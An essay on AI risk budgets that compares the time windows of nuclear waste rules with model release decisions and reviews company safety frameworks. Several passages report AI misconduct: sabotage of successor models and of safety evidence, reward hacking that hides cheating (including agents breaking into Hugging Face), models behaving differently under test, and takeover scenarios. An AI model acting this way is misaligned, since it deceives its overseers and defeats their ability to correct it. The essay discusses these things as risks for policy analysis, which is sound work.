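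The risk from present decisions can't always be separated from the risk from later ones. A reckless release in year 3 could start a race that makes another reckless release likelier in year 14, and the people who made the first would then share responsibility for the second. Regulators at Yucca Mountain hardly had to consider this, because the way waste corrodes doesn't depend on what later generations think of the people who buried it. For AI, an estimate of post-window risk should probably include some of the effect on later decisions, though any figure for that effect would be close to a guess.

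### An invented example: a shutdown and a release

A regulator has a budget of 1% over 10 years and must choose between two plans. The figures are made up.

Under option A, a company runs a dangerous model in its own data centers for five years and then shuts it down permanently. The risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year until the shutdown and zero after that. Under option B, the company publishes a model that nobody can take back. The risk of catastrophe is 0.05% a year for the first 10 years, 0.5% a year for the next 20, and zero after that.

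| Length of window | Total risk, option A | Total risk, option B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 12 years | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 20 years | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| 30 years | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Both plans pass the ten-year test. Option A uses nearly the whole budget and option B uses half of it, so a regulator who goes by the ten-year totals will choose B, although B is ten times as dangerous over 30 years. A window two years longer would reverse the choice, because B will have exceeded the budget by year 12.

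Option B also uses only half the budget, which leaves room for a second release just like it. If the two risks are independent, the releases together use 0.995% of the 1% allowed, but their combined risk over 30 years is 19%.

Renewing the budget every decade wouldn't necessarily solve this. In years 11 to 20, option B carries a risk of 4.9%, nearly five times the new decade's budget of 1%. If the new budget includes inherited risk, option B exceeds it before people in year 11 decide anything. If it includes only risk from their own decisions, option B's later risk never counts against anyone's budget.

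As with the longer-lived container at Yucca Mountain, an option can meet a ten-year budget just by delaying its risk until after the window closes. If option A's five risky years fell in years 11 to 15, its ten-year risk total would be zero, even though the option would be just as dangerous.

A ten-year window counts all later risk as zero, but doubt about a risk is only a reason to discount it. The doubt is serious here, because one could object that nobody can forecast a published model's risk 20 years ahead. Long-range forecasts are much harder to defend for AI than they were for Yucca Mountain, where geologists could study millions of years of rock. Even so, option B in this example is more dangerous than option A unless the chance that its later risk is real falls below about 1 in 20. At 1 in 5, B's expected total is 2.4%, against 1.0% for A. An estimate below 1 in 20 could be reasonable,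 but it would need a supporting argument.

### Can AI cause harm that arrives years later?

Option B's pattern of a small risk at first and a larger one later is an assumption. The first part of that assumption, that the option involves an act nobody can reverse, is the easier part to defend. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, stored as ordinary files. Anyone with the files can copy them or, with enough computing power, run the model. If a company or a thief publishes the weights, the company has no way to find and delete every copy.

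A published model could also become more dangerous with age. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets legal requirements on severe AI risks, treats tests of a model's abilities as only a lower bound on what it may do in use. OpenAI's reason is that people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities and better software to run it in. The same model files could therefore let someone do more in year 11 than in year 1.

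But defenses also improve, and if anyone can download a stronger model by year 11, the old release adds almost nothing to the danger. A release can't be undone, but the claim that its risk rises over time is conjecture. Physicists can measure the half-life of technetium-99, but nobody has made a similar measurement of how long a published model stays dangerous.

Hazardous knowledge can also outlast a model, even if none of its files remain. Someone who learns from a model how to make a weapon will still know how after it is switched off, and can teach others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes, among other dangers, a model that could replace the scarce experts, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whose help a team would now need to develop new chemical and biological weapons. Spreading that expertise would leave more people able to attempt an attack for years after the model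 was gone.

There is little doubt that knowledge lasts and spreads, but an attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out and can get the materials. OpenAI points out that a nuclear weapon still requires fissile material, which is hard to get however good the instructions are. Any estimate of how often new knowledge would lead to a biological attack many years later is conjecture. A company threshold is evidence of concern about such an attack, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

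A model could also cause late harm by sabotaging its successors. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic is concerned that a model with its own goals might manipulate how later models are trained, or tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether those models are safe. Sabotage that takes a day might lead to a catastrophe years later, through a different model.

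Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined this danger for Anthropic and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Those incidents are evidence that models can behave in ways their developers didn't intend, but much weaker evidence that a model would secretly corrupt its successor, which is still conjecture.

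The slowest route is a gradual loss of human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society in small steps, without a hostile AI or a single decisive advance in the technology. Governments and businesses have to take account of people partly because they need people's work, taxes and spending. If AI came to supply most of what those institutions need, they would have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to make them do so.

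Businesses do give AI work that people used to do, so the first step of this argument has evidence behind it, but the next steps are weaker. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. Job losses wouldn't have to end that way, because a government could tax the new production and pay people an income. According to the paper, much of the protection is likely to come from meeting people's needs.

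*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls or people slow it down, the process might stop partway. The catastrophe depends on a conjectural last step, in which people notice the loss but can no longer reverse it.

Gradual loss of control also fits badly into the budget formula, which needs a year for the catastrophe. The AI Futures Project discusses this difficulty for AI takeovers. A late definition might date the takeover to when more than a billion people are dead, and an early one to when the US government can no longer shut down the leading AI companies. If the government loses that power in year 8 and the deaths come in year 25, a ten-year budget includes the catastrophe only under the early definition. The group prefers early definitions because governments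 may have lost the power to intervene long before a late one is met, but it admits that early ones are vague and may be harder to agree on.

### The horizons in current safety frameworks

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold the companies to account, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The frameworks generally rely on capability thresholds, which trigger stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things.

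In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe harm may be. They found that companies didn't seem to be using risk thresholds to make major decisions in 2024. A company could apply a risk threshold directly, by refusing to release any model whose risk exceeds it, or indirectly, by setting capability thresholds at the point where the risk would become too high.

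A capability threshold doesn't need a window. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it crosses the threshold whether the likely attack is next year or in 20 years. A threshold therefore avoids the error in the example of options A and B, but it doesn't limit total risk either. A company could release ten models that each fall just short of a threshold, and the test wouldn't add up their risks.

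Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must decide whether their models' risks are acceptable before going ahead. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, they compare each risk with tiers they defined in advance, based on what the model can do. The companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Defining the tiers early stops a company from relaxing its standards just before a release, but the test doesn't specify a period over which harm must be counted.

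Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a "coverage date", which determines which models the report includes but not how far into the future harm counts. The first report, published in February 2026, assesses a few catastrophic risks that the company considers especially important.

In these frameworks, the policy's sabotage test comes closest to counting risk after the window ends. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI won't commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The harm counts when the model changes the odds, however long the catastrophe takes. But the policy doesn't put a number on "substantially", and the terms "low" and "very low" can't be added up or compared with a 1% budget.

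OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its framework sets no maximum probability or time period, and leaves the decision to accept a risk to a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. But it requires the company to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold, which could draw attention to a danger that grows after release.

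OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Gradual disempowerment might never produce such an incident, so a framework can miss slow harm even without a time limit. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangers by capability. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting that document, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

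Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also centers on capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) mentions "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" in describing its recent revisions, but doesn't appear to give a maximum probability of catastrophe or a date after which harm stops counting.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and it recommended that Anthropic replace its verbal thresholds with numbers tied to risk. If companies follow that advice, they will also have to choose the period over which they count the risk.

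### Proposals that use numbers

A short window can already affect which dangers get attention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of more than 200 experts on the chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts put that chance above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. Five years is a sensible period for deciding what to work on first, but a ranking by five-year risk would put a danger like option B near the bottom.

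Another difficulty is deciding whose risk to count. A report on a meeting about numerical risk tiers, held by the Oxford AI governance group AIGI, notes that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies, while most discussion concerns one company at a time (AIGI, 2025). If ten companies each kept to a 1% budget, their combined risk could be almost 10%.

The proposal closest to an AI risk budget is the AI Futures Project's cap on the risk each leading company may take. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the government would average their estimates. The group's example is less than 1% existential risk per company per month. It thinks the United States could hold the chance of takeover to 40% while staying ahead of China, and it derives the monthly figure from that. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40% comes to about 0.95% per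 company per month.

The group acknowledges that this risk is enormous. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

A monthly cap works more like a dose limit than a budget, because it restricts each month separately and sets no total. If three companies each carried the full 1% risk every month, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42% after 18 months and 60% after 30. A company can also meet the cap by slowing down, without reducing the danger. Suppose moving to a stronger model carries a total step hazard of 0.12. Spread over six months, that is 0.02 a month, which exceeds a cap of 0.01. Spread over a year, it is 0.01 a month, which meets the cap, but the chance of catastrophe from the step is 11% either way. The slower path is safer only if people use the extra months to make the step less dangerous.

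Gan studies a monthly risk cap combined with a deadline for development, which does limit the total risk. In Gan's scenario, a takeoff could last at most 30 months, so one company that kept to 1% a month could not exceed a total of 26%. One of Gan's policies, which starts with safety research and then resumes development, leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. These figures depend on how much danger safety research can remove, which nobody has measured. A total for the takeoff also leaves out any danger from continuing to use such powerful AI afterwards.

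How a monthly cap treats later harm depends on what it means to "incur" risk in a given month. The AI Futures Project would have assessors judge the risk "for a specific future period of time", but doesn't specify how long. It concedes that "myopic" assessments could miss some of the wider effects of AI development, and that companies might keep near-term risk low while neglecting long-run safety research.

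For option B, assessors will record a risk of about 0.004%, far below the 1% cap, if they count only catastrophes that would happen in the month of the release. If they count every catastrophe that the release may eventually cause, they will record about 10%, and the company can't publish the model.

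## Which remedies from waste regulation would work for AI?

Buried waste is passive. Once DOE seals a repository, the metal corrodes and the water moves regardless of what people at the surface want. The NRC's general rule for repositories describes permanent closure as "the end of active human intervention" with respect to the engineered barriers. DOE also knows roughly what it would bury, and physicists have measured how fast it decays.

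Unlike a steel container, an AI model can adapt to the tests people give it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that when developers penalize a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Christiano used to lead safety at the US government's main AI agency and thinks an AI takeover is a serious danger. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay skeptical of most such warnings, similarly explains why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the essay, training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and hide it.

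After a company publishes a model, nobody knows how many copies or altered versions exist, and a copy doesn't decay. People also react in ways that change the danger, such as patching software, passing laws, and building on the model or abandoning it for a better one. DOE could ignore most such reactions, because they hardly affect corrosion 300 meters down. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that an AI forecaster has to guess both where the technology will be in a few decades and how society will respond.

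### How far ahead can anyone forecast AI?

Recent forecasts of AI progress went badly wrong within a year or two, in both directions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert surveyed in late 2025 expected AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that in August 2025 he expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The score was 94% by September 2026.

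Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, depicted AI automating its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to 75%.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the scenario missed by much more. In the workplace records he used, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his adjustments) and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from test scores were 33 and 41 times longer.

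AI did better on tests than many people expected, but much worse in ordinary research work than the tests implied. A forecast of catastrophe depends on both kinds of performance and on what attackers and defenders do with the technology, so it is probably less reliable than a forecast of any one of these.

Experts are unsure, over a span of decades, when AI would outperform strong professionals at nearly all desk work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming that it happens by 2100. A ten-year window that opened in 2026 would close in 2036, before the earlier of those dates.

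### Do these differences favor a short window?

Three considerations favor a short window. Forecasts are weak, and a regulator shouldn't refuse a plan because of a guess about year 25. People may also have better defenses by then. Finally, the danger may come soon. Christiano thinks a swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. If most of the danger falls in the next few years, a short window includes most of it.

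AI models do not decay as radioactive waste does, which is a reason against giving them a short compliance period. Adaptation is another reason, because a model that behaves well for five years may do so only under the conditions of those years. Mistakes are also hard to correct later if nobody knows how many copies of a model exist.

Bad forecasting can also be a reason to avoid a short window, if people are fairly sure that an act is dangerous but don't know when the harm will come. Suppose assessors think the harm is equally likely in any year from year 6 to year 25. A ten-year window then includes only a quarter of the risk, even though the assessors have no evidence that the harm will come late.

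A short compliance period works better for decisions that people can revisit, such as whether to keep running a model, than for acts they can't undo.

### Trying four remedies on two plans

Option A, the model that a company runs for five years and then shuts down, stays within the 1% budget under every remedy below because it adds no risk after year 5. Option B, the published model with a risk of 0.05% a year for ten years and 0.5% a year for the next 20, gets different results.

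| Remedy | Waste precedent | Result for option B |
|---|---|---|
| Report late risk, with no limit on it | Yucca Mountain rule of 2001 | Passes, with 0.5% counted |
| Charge all post-window risk to the budget at the time of the act | The Academy's advice to test the peak "whenever it occurs" | Fails, with 10.0% counted |
| Limit later risk to 0.2% a year | Yucca Mountain rule of 2008 | Fails |
| Limit later risk to 0.6% a year | Yucca Mountain rule of 2008 | Passes |
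| Require new approval every five years | WIPP | Passes at first, and nobody can withdraw it later |

AI authors have proposed rules that resemble some of these remedies, but the table's versions are inferences from the nuclear record.

### Reporting late risk

EPA's 2001 rule required DOE only to publish the later doses. An AI regulator that copied this rule would count B's 0.5% against the budget, publish an estimate of the remaining risk, and allow the release.

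The company would have to estimate the yearly risk beyond the window, which would be just as hard under a binding limit. It would have less reason to understate the figure, since no approval depends on it, but also less reason to work hard on it. If the duty didn't require a number, a company could satisfy it by writing that some long-term risk remains.

Outsiders can check such a figure only if they see the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four researchers at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and that groups like METR get access only if company policies allow it. Anthropic may have had good commercial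 reasons, but a reporting duty that exempted proprietary information would let a company publish a reassuring number and withhold the evidence for it.

### Charging the whole risk at once

If B's whole risk counts on the day of its release, B uses ten times the 1% allowed. This remedy also removes the problem of inherited risk. People in year 11 can start with a fresh budget, because the people who released B should already have counted its later risk.

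The closest proposal in the AI literature is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). It lets a developer fully release a model's weights only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the original model and for versions that others might modify to remove its safeguards. The developer must therefore account for later tampering before release, but the framework sorts models into risk zones rather than counting their risks against a total budget.

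For a full charge, assessors need to estimate how much releasing the model raises the chance of a catastrophe, compared with not releasing it, but they don't need to know when the catastrophe would come. This is harder than an ordinary forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialized AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", it did significantly worse. The experts interviewed thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions.

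A company could game the comparison by choosing a favorable baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that AI companies often judge a model by the risk it adds to some baseline, and that they choose different baselines. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested an open-weight model, released in August 2025, for practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. If each company uses the others' models as its baseline, each can claim to add almost no risk, even if the models together make the knowledge much easier to get.

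The availability of substitutes still matters, because refusing a release does little good if people can download something equivalent elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of such releases, includes global substitutes among the factors a regulator should consider. A regulator could limit the gaming by assessing similar releases as a group and dividing the charge among the companies, but only for companies under its jurisdiction.

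### A separate limit for later years

EPA's 2008 rule sets a looser dose limit after year 10,000. The equivalent for AI would be to keep the 1% budget for the first ten years and cap the risk in each later year. The regulator would reject B, whose later risk is 0.5% a year, if the cap were 0.2%, but would accept it if the cap were 0.6%.

An AI risk budget with the same proportions as the Yucca Mountain rule would allow B. EPA's later limit is 6.7 times the earlier one. A budget of 1% over ten years averages 0.1% a year, so the same ratio would give a later cap of about 0.67% a year.

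Like the monthly cap that the AI Futures Project proposed, a yearly cap doesn't limit total risk, so a plan can meet it by spreading its risk over more time. If B's later risk were spread evenly over 60 years instead of 20, it would be about 0.17% a year and meet the cap, although the total would be the same. Spreading out the dose from waste at least means that no single person receives all of it, but spreading out the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone doesn't make the catastrophe any less bad.

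Assessors would have to estimate when the harm might occur as well as how likely it is, and the forecasting record suggests they would estimate the timing poorly. Incident reports might eventually show whether misuse of a published model was rising, but by then the company couldn't recall the model. The cap would also have to apply to all releases combined.

Writers on AI risk have proposed yearly limits, but not this two-part version. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives probability times severity per unit of time as the preferred way to express risk tolerance, for example as a maximum chance of a given amount of economic damage per year.

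### Approving the plan again every few years

WIPP has to requalify every five years, and the same rule would work well for option A. If tests in year 2 showed that the model's risk was 1% a year instead of 0.2%, the regulator could order the company to switch the model off. For option B, a review in year 5 or year 10 might reveal the danger, but the regulator would have nothing left to approve or refuse.

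A review is useful only while people can still act on it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, cites a similar condition from research on investment. Waiting to decide has value as an option only if the later choice is credible and meaningful and the possible loss in the meantime is limited. The NRC gives itself such a choice for deep repositories by normally requiring a design that would let the operator start retrieving the waste at any time up to 50 years after burial begins.

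An AI company could create a similar period by running a model in its own data centers before deciding whether to publish it. Suppose there is an even chance that option B's later risk is real, and two years of such use would show whether it is. Publishing at once carries an expected risk of about 5%. Waiting two years and publishing only if the later risk is absent carries an expected risk of about 0.35%, if use in the data centers is as risky as B's early years. *Metis AI* (2026) recounts that the economists Arrow and Fisher called the benefit of keeping such a choice open "quasi-option value". The size of the benefit in this example depends heavily on the assumption that two years would settle the question. If B becomes dangerous because people in year 11 have better software to run it in, the trial might not reveal the risk.

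As long as the act stays reversible, assessors at each review have to estimate the risk only until the next one. *CENTRY* proposes updating the estimates continually as evidence comes in. Outside engineers could also check who holds copies of the model and whether the shutdown procedure works, neither of which requires a long forecast. But thieves could turn option A into something like option B by stealing the weights, so the engineers would have to check the company's security too.

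A company could weaken the reviews by making its model hard to do without, for example by getting hospitals or banks to depend on it. It could also press for easier tests. The Business Times opinion article *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them under competitive pressure. The model might also pass by behaving differently during tests, a problem EPA doesn't have when it reviews WIPP.

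### Would the numbers be worth anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to using any of these estimates in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a track record. People can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There are no similar cases and no reliable theory for human extinction caused by AI.

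In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%, a 48-fold range. Option B would pass a full charge if assessors lowered their estimate of its later risk to about a twentieth. If assessors disagreed as much about B as those experts did about extinction, the choice of assessor could determine whether B passes.

Track records wouldn't show whose estimate to trust. The AI experts' median was 3%, while the median for superforecasters, who have proven records on other questions, was 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored participants on 38 questions about nearer events and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

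Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell them apart. This is a serious problem for a 1% budget, because the second forecaster would count a release with almost no risk as using up the whole budget. Overestimates could block useful open models for years, and nobody could prove the estimates wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who want to restrict what others may do should have to justify their numbers.

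Other writers want more numerical estimates, so that people can criticize them. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, MIRI, a research institute that expects disaster if companies build superintelligence on their current path, invites people who disagree to quantify their beliefs. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues that stated probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress well. That works for forecasts of next year's test scores, but not for forecasts of a catastrophe in year 14. Numbers are still useful there for showing which step of an argument people disagree about.

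The problem remains if the regulator leaves out the distant years, because that treats option B's later risk as zero, and zero has no better support than 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor could consistently reply that the regulator should drop the budget too, since they favor policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

A regulator could use ranges instead of single figures. If assessors put B's total risk between 2% and 20%, B fails a 1% budget even at the low end. If they put it between 0.6% and 12%, the range doesn't decide the case, and the rule has to specify who must produce more evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that Britain's nuclear industry uses two thresholds: a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and risks in between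 leave room for judgment. A company might widen its range to avoid a clear refusal, so it should bear the burden of proof in undecided cases.

AI regulators could also borrow fixed assumptions from the Yucca Mountain rule, which requires DOE to assume that society, human biology and technology stay constant (text on FindLaw). Holding technology constant would be risky for AI, because changes in technology may cause the danger. Suppose B's risk rises after year 10 only because attackers get better tools. If a rule froze technology at today's level, B's estimated risk would stay at 0.05% a year and total 1.5% over 30 years, rather than 10%. A regulator could instead require every company to assume the same rates of improvement in attackers' tools and in defenses. Those rates might be wrong, but a company couldn't choose assumptions that favored its own model.

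A reversibility test is the remedy that depends least on forecasting. Before a release, the company would have to show that it could withdraw everything the release puts into other people's hands, and how long that would take. Option A passes if its security is good. Option B fails, and no estimate of the risk in year 20 is needed to show it. The 50-year retrieval rule is a nuclear precedent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes part of this test in an example decision record about a fictional robot maker, which has an entry for whether the decision can be reversed.

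If applied to every model, the test would also block the publication of harmless ones, so a regulator should apply it only to models above some level of dangerous ability. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably still object, since the burden would fall on open models. The test can also miss harm from dangerous knowledge that people gained from option A before its shutdown.
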